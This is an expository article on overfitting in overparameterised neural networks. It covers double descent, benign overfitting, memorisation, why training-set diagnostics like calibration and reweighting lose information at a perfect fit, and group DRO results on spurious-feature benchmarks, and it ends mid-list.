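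The norm of the weights also peaked at $N = 10{,}000$. With just enough features, there is essentially one exact fit, and it has to match every random quirk in the data. Adding features allows other exact fits, including smoother ones. In a smaller demonstration with ten data points, the scaled norm fell from about 695 with 40 random features to 159 with 4,000, and the curve through the points became visibly smoother.

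Nakkiran and colleagues later found double descent in modern deep networks. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) explains that it can appear as a model grows or as training continues. The paper illustrates this with ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 epochs, with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) shows that adding examples can make a model of fixed size worse on new data by pushing it towards the peak in test error.

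Developers may never see this double descent curve in practice. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that Nakkiran and colleagues found the effect most prominent with added label noise and weaker with early stopping. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it is generally absent from studies of how language models improve with size.

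### When fitting noise does little harm

A model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as the best possible model. Researchers call this benign overfitting. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) showed that for this to happen with minimum-norm fits, the noise must be spread across many directions in which new inputs barely vary.

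Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, whose inputs vary strongly along ten directions (variance 1) and weakly along 100,000 others (variance 0.0001). The dot product of an input's weak part with itself is about $100{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 10$, but the dot product of two different inputs' weak parts is typically only about 0.03 in size. To correct an error of 1 on one training example, the model can add a tenth of that example's weak part to its weights. This changes its prediction for a new input by about 0.003. A thousand such corrections with random signs change that prediction by about 0.1 in total, or 0.01 when squared, so fitting all the noise this way adds only about 1% of the noise variance to the squared error on new inputs.

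In general, let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \ldots$ be the variances of the inputs along each direction. Up to constant factors, the noise adds this much to the squared error on new data:

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R}\right), \qquad R = \frac{(\lambda_{k^*+1} + \lambda_{k^*+2} + \cdots)^2}{\lambda_{k^*+1}^2 + \lambda_{k^*+2}^2 + \cdots}$$

Here $k^*$ is the number of strong directions and $R$ is the effective number of weak ones. In the example, $k^*/n$ and $n/R$ are both 1%. With only 2,000 weak directions instead of 100,000, $n/R$ would be 0.5 and the noise would substantially increase the error on new data. The total variance of the inputs must also be small compared with $n$, or the fit distorts the signal.

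"Benign" here means only that fitting the noise adds little error on new data. The result also depends on the kind of fit. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* shows that for some other norms, the result can differ greatly between Gaussian inputs and inputs from another distribution.

### Why rare subtypes can make memorisation necessary

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that memorisation can be necessary for the best accuracy on new data. Each class is a mixture of subtypes, such as herons at dusk, and many subtypes are rare, so many subtypes appear only once in a training set. If the rest of the data doesn't reveal the label of such an example, the model can fit it only by memorising it.

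Suppose a training set of 1,000 bird photographs includes 100 that are each the only example of their subtype. Fifty of these subtypes each make up one in 1,000 of all birds, and the other fifty each make up one in a million. Memorising the fifty more common subtypes could raise accuracy on new photographs by up to 5 percentage points, while memorising the others would add almost nothing. But with only one photograph of each, the network has no way to separate the common subtypes from the rare ones, so the best strategy is to memorise all 100.

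Feldman also analysed a larger case, with $n = 50,000$ examples and 50,000 subtypes, in which the $i$-th most common subtype has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are the only example of their subtype, and each of these that a model fails to fit adds at least about $0.47/n$ to its expected error. With ten equally common classes, a model that doesn't fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best algorithm, which is about 15%.

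The argument extends to some wrong labels. If an example is the only one of its subtype, its label is still the best evidence available, as long as it is more likely to be right than any other label. But if a mislabelled example is among many similar ones, the others reveal the right label, and memorising the wrong one can do harm.

Feldman's argument assumes that learning the label of one heron at dusk helps with the next one. He proves this for some linear classifiers and considers it likely for deep networks. He also points to networks trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can influence the result and so prevents the network from memorising individual labels. In one study, these networks scored 98% on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, a set of house numbers, while the same networks trained without privacy scored 99.2% and 92.8%. The drop in accuracy fits the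 theory, but private training also adds noise, which may account for some of it.

### Harmless, harmful and catastrophic memorisation

Memorisation can also replace learning. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with a small regression task in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*. One input feature determined the true answer, and the labels contained noise. The other features were random numbers specific to each example, like the name tags above. The researchers varied only the strength of these random features, and trained each model until its training loss was below $10^{-6}$.

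| Strength of example-specific features | What the model did | Predictions on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Learned the true curve and used the example-specific features to fit the leftover noise | Good |
| 0.001 | Learned the curve only partly and used the example-specific features for much of the rest | Poor |
| 0 | Bent the curve itself to pass through every noisy label | Very poor |

The example-specific features have to be strong enough to absorb the noise, but weak enough that the true pattern is still easier to learn. Bayat and colleagues write that early stopping can generally prevent the catastrophic case, in which these features are absent. They say that memorisation benefits predictions when the features are weak, but the experiment shows only that it did no harm. The test was also favourable, because the good predictions they describe were for new inputs that had no example-specific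 features.

These results are consistent with Feldman's, because they concern a different kind of memorisation, though both kinds lead to a perfect fit. In Feldman's model, a memorised label carries information about other examples of the same subtype. In the harmful case of Bayat and colleagues, the network memorises examples that it could have predicted from the true pattern.

### How prior information sets the right training error

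Cheng and Barber (2026), in *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, asked what training error the best possible predictor would have. They studied overparameterised linear regression in which the true weights come from a known probability distribution, the prior. Any model that predicts nearly as well as the best one must also have nearly the same training error $T$, measured as average squared error, and

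$$\frac{\sigma^4}{V + \sigma^2} \;\le\; T \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^4}{1/J + \sigma^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, and $V$ is the variance of the noiseless answers under the prior. The Fisher information $J$ is large when the prior concentrates the answers tightly, for instance near a few simple patterns.

If the noise variance is at most $1/J$, the best predictor has to fit the labels more closely than the noise level, and almost exactly if the noise is far smaller. If the noise variance is at least $V$, fitting the labels too closely makes predictions worse. When the prior is Gaussian and $V$ and $1/J$ are both 1, a noise variance of 0.01 gives the best predictor a training error of about 0.0001, or 1% of the noise variance. With a noise variance of 100, its training error is about 99, so it fits hardly any of the noise.

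A prior that strongly favours simple answers has a very small $1/J$, so near-exact fitting is necessary only when there is almost no noise. When the noise variance is between $1/J$ and $V$, there is no simple rule, and the best training error as a share of the noise can rise and fall repeatedly as the noise increases. The theory covers only linear models, and developers rarely know $V$, $J$ or the noise variance, but it does explain why neither "always fit everything" nor "never fit the noise" is good general advice.

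### Learning a rule and its exceptions

Some tasks require learning a general pattern and memorising individual cases. English speakers form "jumped" by rule but have to remember "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a model of such tasks in which a linear rule labels most of the examples and the rest, the "facts", have random labels. During training, the facts are indistinguishable from label noise, but a good model must also return their labels afterwards.

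A linear model can't do both well, since weights that follow the rule get half the facts wrong. In one case with 10% facts, a linear model and two kernel models all reached an error of 20.8% on new examples of the rule after tuning, close to the best possible 20.1%. However, the kernel models offered much better combinations of rule learning and recall. These models predict by comparing an input with every training example, and in this setting the comparison behaves like

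$$K(\rho) = \mu_1^2\,\rho + \mu_\star^2\,\rho^2$$

where $\rho$ is the similarity of the two inputs. It is 1 when a training example meets itself and about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size for two different inputs with $d$ numbers each. The squared part is therefore almost zero except when an input meets itself, so the model can use it to store facts while the linear part learns the rule. For kernel models trained with squared loss, one ratio of $\mu_1$ to $\mu_\star$ allows perfect recall together with the lowest error on the rule that these models can reach.

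Farné and colleagues also tested image networks on 6,144 CIFAR-10 photographs. Cats and dogs had their true labels, while 1,228 cars had random ones. The researchers froze each network's features and fitted only the last layer, with different amounts of regularisation. With untrained random features, the version that was most accurate on new cats and dogs failed to reproduce many of the car labels. With the features of a trained four-layer network, the most accurate version still reproduced every car label, so a looser fit would not have improved its accuracy on new cats and dogs. But cars look quite different from cats and dogs. Wrong labels on some of the cats would have been a harder test, because they would have conflicted directly with the rule for telling cats from dogs.

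### Are neural networks special?

Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that neither double descent nor benign overfitting is unique to neural networks. Researchers had described double descent by 1989, and Belkin and colleagues also found it in random forests, which average many decision trees. Wilson demonstrates benign overfitting with a degree-150 polynomial, using a penalty that grows with the power of each term. The polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, another older statistical model, fits CIFAR-10 with some wrong labels and still predicts new images reasonably well, as Inception did.

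Wilson calls the common ingredient a soft inductive bias: the model can represent almost anything but prefers simple answers. Theory from well before deep learning turns this into a guarantee. If one can compress a trained model to $C$ bits, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

$$\text{error on new data} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2 + 2 \ln C + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 50,000 examples, zero training error and $\delta = 0.05$, a network that compresses to 2,000 bits has an error of at most 12%. Storing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, which raises the bound above 100%. Compressed size can therefore distinguish between networks that all have zero training error. A refined version of this approach guaranteed an error of at most 16.6% for a CIFAR-10 network with millions of parameters. Such a bound covers only the average error and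 does not identify which examples the network will get wrong.

Wilson still regards it as an open question why larger networks seem to favour simpler answers more strongly. One possibility is that simple fits take up most of the space of exact fits. Madhow and Wang (*Deep lifts*, 2026) tested this idea mathematically by analysing a ReLU network chosen at random from all those of a given size that fit the training data. If a much smaller network also fits the data, the randomly chosen network will probably predict well given enough examples, because the large network can reproduce the small one in an enormous number of ways. The network can therefore predict well even if training doesn't favour simple fits. The guarantee can still hold when some labels are wrong, but its error bound grows with the share of wrong labels multiplied by the network's width. At a width of 100, the bound is uninformative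 unless well under 1% of the labels are wrong.

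## What training-set diagnostics lose when every label is fitted

To find out which examples a network will get wrong, developers often start with training-set diagnostics, which are computed from the network's outputs on its own training examples. Once a network fits every label, most of these diagnostics give the same result for a good network as for a bad one.

### Errors, label noise and accuracy per group

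Suppose a small network trains on 1,000 bird photographs, 600 labelled "landbird" and 400 labelled "waterbird", and misclassifies 90 of them. An overparameterised network classifies all 1,000 correctly, so its list of training errors is empty.

A confusion matrix counts how often a classifier gives each answer for each label. The two classifiers might produce these counts:

| Given label | Small: "landbird" | Small: "waterbird" | Large: "landbird" | Large: "waterbird" |
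|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 570 | 30 | 600 | 0 |
| Waterbird | 60 | 340 | 0 | 400 |

The small classifier gets 15% of waterbirds wrong but only 5% of landbirds, so a developer would know that waterbirds need attention. The large network's training confusion matrix is zero off the diagonal, and the diagonal only gives the number of photographs with each label.

The training-set confusion matrix is still useful partway through training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. The network could tell the two common classes apart by step 40, common classes from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare classes from each other by step 183. A developer who checked the matrix at step 100 would have seen that the rare classes were the problem.

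Training error can also be used to estimate label noise. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a model that has learned the true pattern and cannot memorise exceptions will have a training error of about 5%. An interpolating network has zero training error however many labels are wrong, so the estimate is always zero.

Some of the information missing from a network's outputs can still be found in its hidden layers. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on partly or wholly random labels and then classified new images from the output of a hidden layer. For each class, they found the main directions in which that layer's outputs varied, and assigned each new image to the class whose directions it matched best. With one exception, this method, applied to at least one layer, predicted the true labels much more accurately than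 the network itself did. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it improved accuracy by as much as 119%, more than doubling it, even though it used only the corrupted labels.

Like the error list, training accuracy per group is uninformative when a network gets every training example right, because it is then 100% in every group. Sagawa and colleagues found training accuracy of at least 99.9% for every group in Waterbirds and two other datasets, but accuracy on new examples from the worst group was as low as 41%.

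### Calibration

A network's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it predicts. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on about 80% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and averaged the difference between accuracy and confidence:

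$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. On a training set that the network fits perfectly, the accuracy is 1 in every bin. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, show that the formula then reduces to

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{train}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

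where $p_i$ is the probability of the given label. If that probability is typically 0.999, the training ECE is about 0.001, whether or not the network's confidence is justified on new images. Further training brings it even closer to zero.

Guo and colleagues found that networks of the time were often overconfident on new images, unlike those of a decade earlier. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident, and it then becomes more confident on new images too. In one of their runs, the loss on test images rose while the test error fell from 29% to 27%.

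Morosini and colleagues compared training and test calibration for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, using four optimisers, which are variants of gradient descent:

| Optimiser | Training accuracy | Training ECE | Test accuracy | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 100.0% | 0.000 | 75.2% | 0.081 |
| AdamW | 100.0% | 0.000 | 80.7% | 0.061 |
| Muon | 99.5% | 0.003 | 80.3% | 0.065 |
| SAM | 100.0% | 0.006 | 85.0% | 0.020 |

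The network with the worst training calibration had the best calibration on new images. Morosini and colleagues also tried a modified loss meant to improve calibration. With all four optimisers, it raised the expected calibration error (ECE) on the training set and lowered it on the test set, though with SAM the test improvement was within the noise. So choosing a network by its training calibration could be worse than ignoring training calibration.

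In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) found that networks trained with cross-entropy usually have an expected calibration error (ECE) near zero on the training set, even when their training error is still high. Morosini and colleagues found an exception in a small network, whose training ECE rose midway through training. Carrell and colleagues also found that the difference between test and training ECE was at most the difference between test and training error. Good calibration on the training set therefore carries over to new data if the model's generalisation gap is small. An interpolating network has zero training error, so the limit is its entire test error. Its test ECE approaches that limit if it becomes almost certain of every prediction, because its confidence is then close to 1 while its accuracy is 1 minus the test error.

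Calibration error depends on when training stops. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and found the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on held-out images at epoch 60. Ordinary training ended with an accuracy of 94.6% and an ECE of 3.4%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 76.8% and 9.2%. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) suggests that image classifiers vary so much in calibration because developers care about test error and often keep training while the test loss rises.

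The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides all the network's scores by one number $T$. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this leaves accuracy unchanged. Developers have to choose $T$ on held-out data, because on a perfectly fitted training set a smaller $T$ always lowers the loss. Minimising that loss would push $T$ towards zero, where the network becomes completely certain of every answer.

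Squared loss pushes a network's score for the given label towards 1 and its other scores towards 0. With ten classes, applying softmax to scores of 1 and 0 gives the given label a probability of only $e/(e+9)$, or about 0.23. Morosini and colleagues found that networks trained with squared loss are severely underconfident on their training data even when they classify it correctly.

### Why reweighting stops working

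A developer who knows that a network does badly on some group can give that group's examples more weight in the loss. This works for small models. Suppose 90 examples have the label 0, 10 have the label 1, and a model predicts one number for all of them. Under squared loss, the best number is 0.1. If the developer gives the two groups equal total weight, it becomes 0.5. But a model with a separate parameter for each group predicts 0 and 1 exactly, whatever the weights.

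In general, let $\ell_i \ge 0$ be the loss on example $i$, $q_i > 0$ its weight, and $L_g$ the average loss in group $g$. If every $\ell_i$ is zero, then

$$\sum_i q_i\,\ell_i = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_g L_g = 0$$

Neither quantity can fall below zero, so a perfect fit is optimal for any choice of weights. It is also optimal for group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method Sagawa and colleagues used to minimise the loss on the worst-performing group.

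In linear regression, example weights don't affect which of the many perfect fits gradient descent finds. They change only how much of each training input it adds to the parameters, and only one perfect fit can be reached this way from a given starting point. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved this even for weights that change during training, as in group DRO, provided that the inputs are linearly independent and the training loss goes to zero. They extended the result to very wide networks, where the final predictions of weighted training come arbitrarily close to those of ordinary training as the width grows.

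Cross-entropy loss never quite reaches zero, so it needs a separate argument. Let the margin $m$ be the score of the given label minus the highest other score. When $m$ is large and there are two classes, the loss is about $e^{-m}$, and a weight of $q$ turns it into

$$q\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln q)}$$

Giving a training example a weight of 256 has the same effect as lowering its margin by 5.5. Margins keep growing during training, so this fixed amount matters less and less. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally explains why the effect of the weights fades.

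Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had already observed this fading in experiments. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks called dogs. After 1,000 epochs, they had no clear effect. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The first figure is slightly inflated relative to the second, because each weighted "model" was a majority vote of nine networks. Byrd and Lipton found the same fading in a language model that classified whether two sentences meant the same thing.

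Zhao and Thrampoulidis explain the early effect of reweighting with a simplified model in which the network learns each distinction between classes at its own speed. If the common classes have $R$ times as many examples as the rare ones, the network learns to tell the common classes apart about $\sqrt{R}$ times as fast as the rare ones. Suitable weights make these speeds equal but don't change the solution the network eventually reaches, so reweighting can help if training stops early.

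Importance weights do not always lose their effect. Byrd and Lipton found that weight decay restored some of it, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, but dropout did not. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) shows that losses that fall more slowly than cross-entropy do respond to weights. If the loss behaves like $1/m$, where $m$ is the margin, an example with a weight of 256 needs a margin 256 times as large to reach the same loss, and this factor does not shrink as training continues. The equivalence between weighted and unweighted training also isn't exact in ordinary networks. On Waterbirds, group DRO did better than ordinary training on the worst group even though both fitted every training image. Importance weights also matter when the trainable part of the model is small, and *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies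 how to choose them when developers retrain only a network's last layer.

### The fading gradient

Some diagnostics use gradients instead of errors. For cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to the score $z_k$ of label $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability and $y_k$ is 1 for the given label and 0 for the others. If a network gets an example wrong, the given label has a probability of at most 0.5, so its slope is at least 0.5 in size. At a probability of 0.99 the slope is only 0.01, and at 0.999 it is 0.001.

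Hard-example mining concentrates training on the examples with the largest losses or gradients. These examples stand out before the network fits its data. Afterwards, a memorised image of a heron at dusk may have nearly the same gradient as an image of a gull that the network would have recognised anyway. Xie and colleagues measured a similar effect on CIFAR-10 after splitting the images into two groups by the network's confidence at epoch 60. As ordinary training continued, confidence on the uncertain group rose until it was close to that on the certain group.

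Influence functions estimate how the loss on a test example $z$ would change if a training example $z_i$ counted for slightly more. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* gives the formula, which in simplified notation is

$$I(z_i, z) = -\nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i)$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The chain rule makes $p - y$ a factor of $\nabla L(z_i)$, so that gradient is close to zero for every well-fitted example. Under cross-entropy, the curvature in $H$ tends to fade as well, which leaves the estimate as a ratio of two very small quantities.

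*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that influence estimates were fairly accurate in small, shallow networks but often wrong in deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. Their accuracy also depended on weight decay and the choice of test example. The fading gradient is a plausible cause, but nobody has shown that it is the main one. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) points to the number of input features, since small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the test example's gradient. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues call the reason for the fragility unclear and also examine whether the usual checks on the estimates are sound.

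### When training results stay informative

Sorting the fitted examples by their remaining loss may still reveal unusual or mislabelled ones. Developers can also save the network's outputs from early in training, when losses differ more between examples.

Strong regularisation keeps the network from fitting every training example. Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on large parameters to 10,000 times its usual strength on Waterbirds. Ordinary training then reached 97.6% accuracy on the training set but only 35.7% on its worst group, so the failure was visible without any new images. Training accuracy still overstated accuracy on new images for small groups. With the penalty and group DRO combined, accuracy on new images was 15.4 percentage points below training accuracy for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point below for the largest. Weaker regularisation would probably not have worked,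 since Zhai and colleagues show that regularisation can make reweighted training differ much from ordinary training only if it noticeably reduces the fit to the training data.

Training results also stay informative if the network makes only one pass over the data, because its loss on each new example is then a held-out loss.

### A simple classifier on self-supervised features

Training error can stay informative even when most of the system is overparameterised. In self-supervised learning, a large network learns features from photographs without their labels, for instance by learning to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph. The developer then freezes the network and fits a simple, usually linear, classifier from the features to the labels. The network can memorise the photographs, but it never receives the labels, and the classifier has too little capacity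 to memorise them.

In *For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably* (2020), Bansal, Kaplun and Barak trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, using features from a method called SimCLR. It reached 94% accuracy on the training set and 92% on the test set. When they randomised all the labels, training accuracy fell to 22%, whereas the Inception network of Zhang and colleagues had stayed at 100%. In a blog post, *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, they report that training and test accuracy fell together as they added label noise, so training accuracy remained a guide to test accuracy.

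They also proved a bound on the generalisation gap. Imagine replacing a small share $\eta$ of the training labels, say 5%, with random ones and training again. Let $\text{Train}$ and $\text{Test}$ be the accuracies without this noise. Let $\text{Train}_\eta$ be the accuracy on the whole training set after noisy training, and $\text{Wrong}_\eta$ the accuracy on just the examples that received wrong labels. All four measure agreement with the original labels. Then

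$$\text{Train} - \text{Test} = \underbrace{(\text{Train} - \text{Train}_\eta)}_{\text{robustness}} + \underbrace{(\text{Train}_\eta - \text{Wrong}_\eta)}_{\text{memorisation}} + \underbrace{(\text{Wrong}_\eta - \text{Test})}_{\text{rationality}}$$

because the middle terms cancel. Replacing any negative bracket with zero gives an upper bound. The robustness gap is the accuracy lost to the noise. The memorisation gap is large if the classifier repeats the wrong labels it trained on. The rationality gap is positive only if a wrong label for a photograph leads to better predictions on it than no label at all, which would be strange.

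For an interpolating network with 5% noise, $\text{Wrong}_\eta$ is zero because the network has memorised the wrong labels. The robustness gap is at most 0.05, the memorisation gap is about 0.95 and the rationality gap is zero. The bound on the generalisation gap is therefore about 1, which any classifier satisfies. For SimCLR features, the three gaps were 0.22, 0.78 and 0.97 percentage points, which add up to the actual generalisation gap of 1.97 points.

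The main theorem limits the memorisation gap:

$$\text{memorisation gap} \le \frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{C}{2n}}$$

Here $C$ measures how much information the simple classifier's predictions carry about which labels are wrong. The features do not depend on the labels, so label noise can affect the predictions only through the simple classifier. If $C$ is small, accuracy on the mislabelled examples must be close to overall accuracy. The bound does not depend on the size of the feature network.

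The theorem gives a useful bound only when $C$ is very small. With 50,000 examples and 5% noise, a bound of 10% requires $C$ to be at most about 3.6 bits. The length of the classifier's description is an upper bound on $C$, but it is normally far too large to help. Bansal and colleagues instead estimated $C$ by repeating the noisy training 20 times on CIFAR-10. For some models, the resulting upper bound on the generalisation gap was between 5 and 10%. For two ImageNet models, it was 47 to 48%, and for some CIFAR-10 models with actual gaps of 12 to 13 points, it was 100%.

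The rationality gap is still a weak point, because the theorem does not limit it and measuring it requires held-out examples. Bansal and colleagues describe a feature network that produces excellent features for its training photographs and all zeros for any others. A simple classifier trained on these features would have high training accuracy and a small memorisation gap, but it could only guess on new photographs. They consider this unlikely in practice, partly because they proved that a training procedure with a positive rationality gap can be turned into a more accurate one. The new procedure adds each new photograph to the training set with a random label and retrains before predicting, which is far too slow to be practical.

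## How failing groups hide behind perfect training accuracy

Sagawa and colleagues measured how badly a network can fail despite fitting its training data perfectly. They took networks already trained on large general datasets and trained them further on three narrower tasks: the image classifier ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI.

CelebA has 162,770 training photographs, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair. Gender is the spurious feature, because only 1,387 of the photographs show blond men. MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the network has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nobody" are the spurious feature, because they often appear in contradictions. The smallest group has 1,521 pairs, in which the second sentence contains such a word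 but still follows from the first.

After ordinary training, which fitted every group almost perfectly, average test accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds, 94.8% on CelebA and 82.5% on MultiNLI. But test accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7%, respectively. The CelebA figure is worse than random guessing. Such failures barely affect the averages. Getting 40% of the waterbirds on land wrong, for example, lowers the Waterbirds average by only about half a percentage point.

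### Group DRO with and without a perfect fit

Group DRO minimises the highest training loss of any group. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it takes an example from some group, multiplies that group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the weights so that they sum to one. It then updates the parameters using the example's gradient, scaled by the group's weight. Groups with high losses therefore gain influence. Once the network fits every example, $\ell$ is close to zero in all groups, so the weights hardly change and there is almost no gradient for them to scale.

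Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with ordinary training at default settings, then prevented a perfect fit either by penalising large parameters much more heavily or by stopping training early, after one epoch for images and three for text. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

| Setting | Dataset | Ordinary, training | Ordinary, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
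|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Default | CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| Default | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
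| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

With default settings, group DRO made almost no difference to worst-group test accuracy on CelebA and MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds it reached 76.9%, against 60.0% for standard training. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly and don't discuss this difference. One possible reason for the gap is that cross-entropy loss never quite reaches zero, so the group weights can still affect which perfect fit the network approaches.

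When the network could no longer fit every training example, group DRO improved worst-group accuracy on all three datasets but lowered average accuracy by one to three percentage points. The exception was the strong penalty on MultiNLI, which left BERT's worst-group accuracy the same or lower.

Regularisation did not help ordinary training. On Waterbirds, worst-group test accuracy fell from 60.0% with a perfect fit to 21.3% with the strong penalty and 6.7% with early stopping. So the perfect fit reduced the failure on rare groups rather than causing it. But it did harm by removing the training errors that would have revealed the failure and that group DRO needs to correct it.

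Under the strong penalty, small groups still had a larger generalisation gap than large ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant chosen on the validation set. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training concentrates on the small group. Worst-group test accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell by about three points.

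Group DRO can only protect groups that the developer has identified. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that the method needs a group label for every training and validation example, which developers often don't have. But the labels don't have to be perfect. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy was still 78.9%, compared with 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty. The training data must also include some exceptions. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) points out that group-based methods have no exceptions to learn from if every training bird appears on its usual background.

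### How memorising exceptions protects a spurious feature

Bayat and colleagues explain the hidden failures with a simple model of the data. Each example has a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, both either $+1$ or $-1$, and the input is

$$x = (y,\; \gamma a,\; \epsilon)$$

The core feature $y$ always matches the label. The spurious feature $\gamma a$ matches it in a share $\rho$ of the training examples, but in only half of the test examples. If $\gamma$ is greater than 1, the spurious feature is stronger than the core feature and the network learns it faster. The term $\epsilon$ is a list of $d$ random numbers specific to each example, as in the regression task. The full set-up also allows some noise in the core and spurious features, which the proof omits.

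Bayat and colleagues trained a model on such data with $\rho = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 5$. Without the example-specific numbers, the model first learned the spurious feature and classified the majority correctly. The high losses on the minority examples then pushed it towards the core feature until it classified both groups correctly, including new examples. With the example-specific numbers, the model also learned the spurious feature first, but then used those numbers to memorise the minority. The training loss went to zero, so it no longer pushed the model towards the core feature, and the model failed on new minority examples.

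A version with ten training examples is small enough to work out by hand. In nine of them the spurious feature agrees with the label, and in one it doesn't. Let $\gamma = 5$, and replace the random numbers with a private feature for each example, with a squared size of 30, that is zero in all other examples. With cross-entropy loss, gradient descent on a linear model tends towards the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 for its correct label, apart from an overall scale. Those weights produce these scores:

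| Example | From core feature | From spurious feature | From private feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, in training | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Minority, in training | 0.125 | −0.625 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Majority, new | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Minority, new | 0.125 | −0.625 | 0 | −0.5 |

A negative total means a wrong answer. The model fits all ten training examples equally well, but gets every new minority example wrong. Without the private features, the smallest weights that fit the data are 1 for the core feature and 0 for the spurious one, so the model is always right.

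### What the theorem covers

Bayat and colleagues prove a general version for a linear model trained with cross-entropy and a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. The number of examples $n$ goes to infinity and $\lambda$ goes to zero, but slowly enough that $\lambda\sqrt{n}$ still goes to infinity. The spurious feature must agree with the label in more than 50.1% of the training examples. Training accuracy is then perfect, and there are two cases:

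- If the example-specific features shrink to nothing, the model relies only on the core feature and predicts $y$ correctly on new examples.
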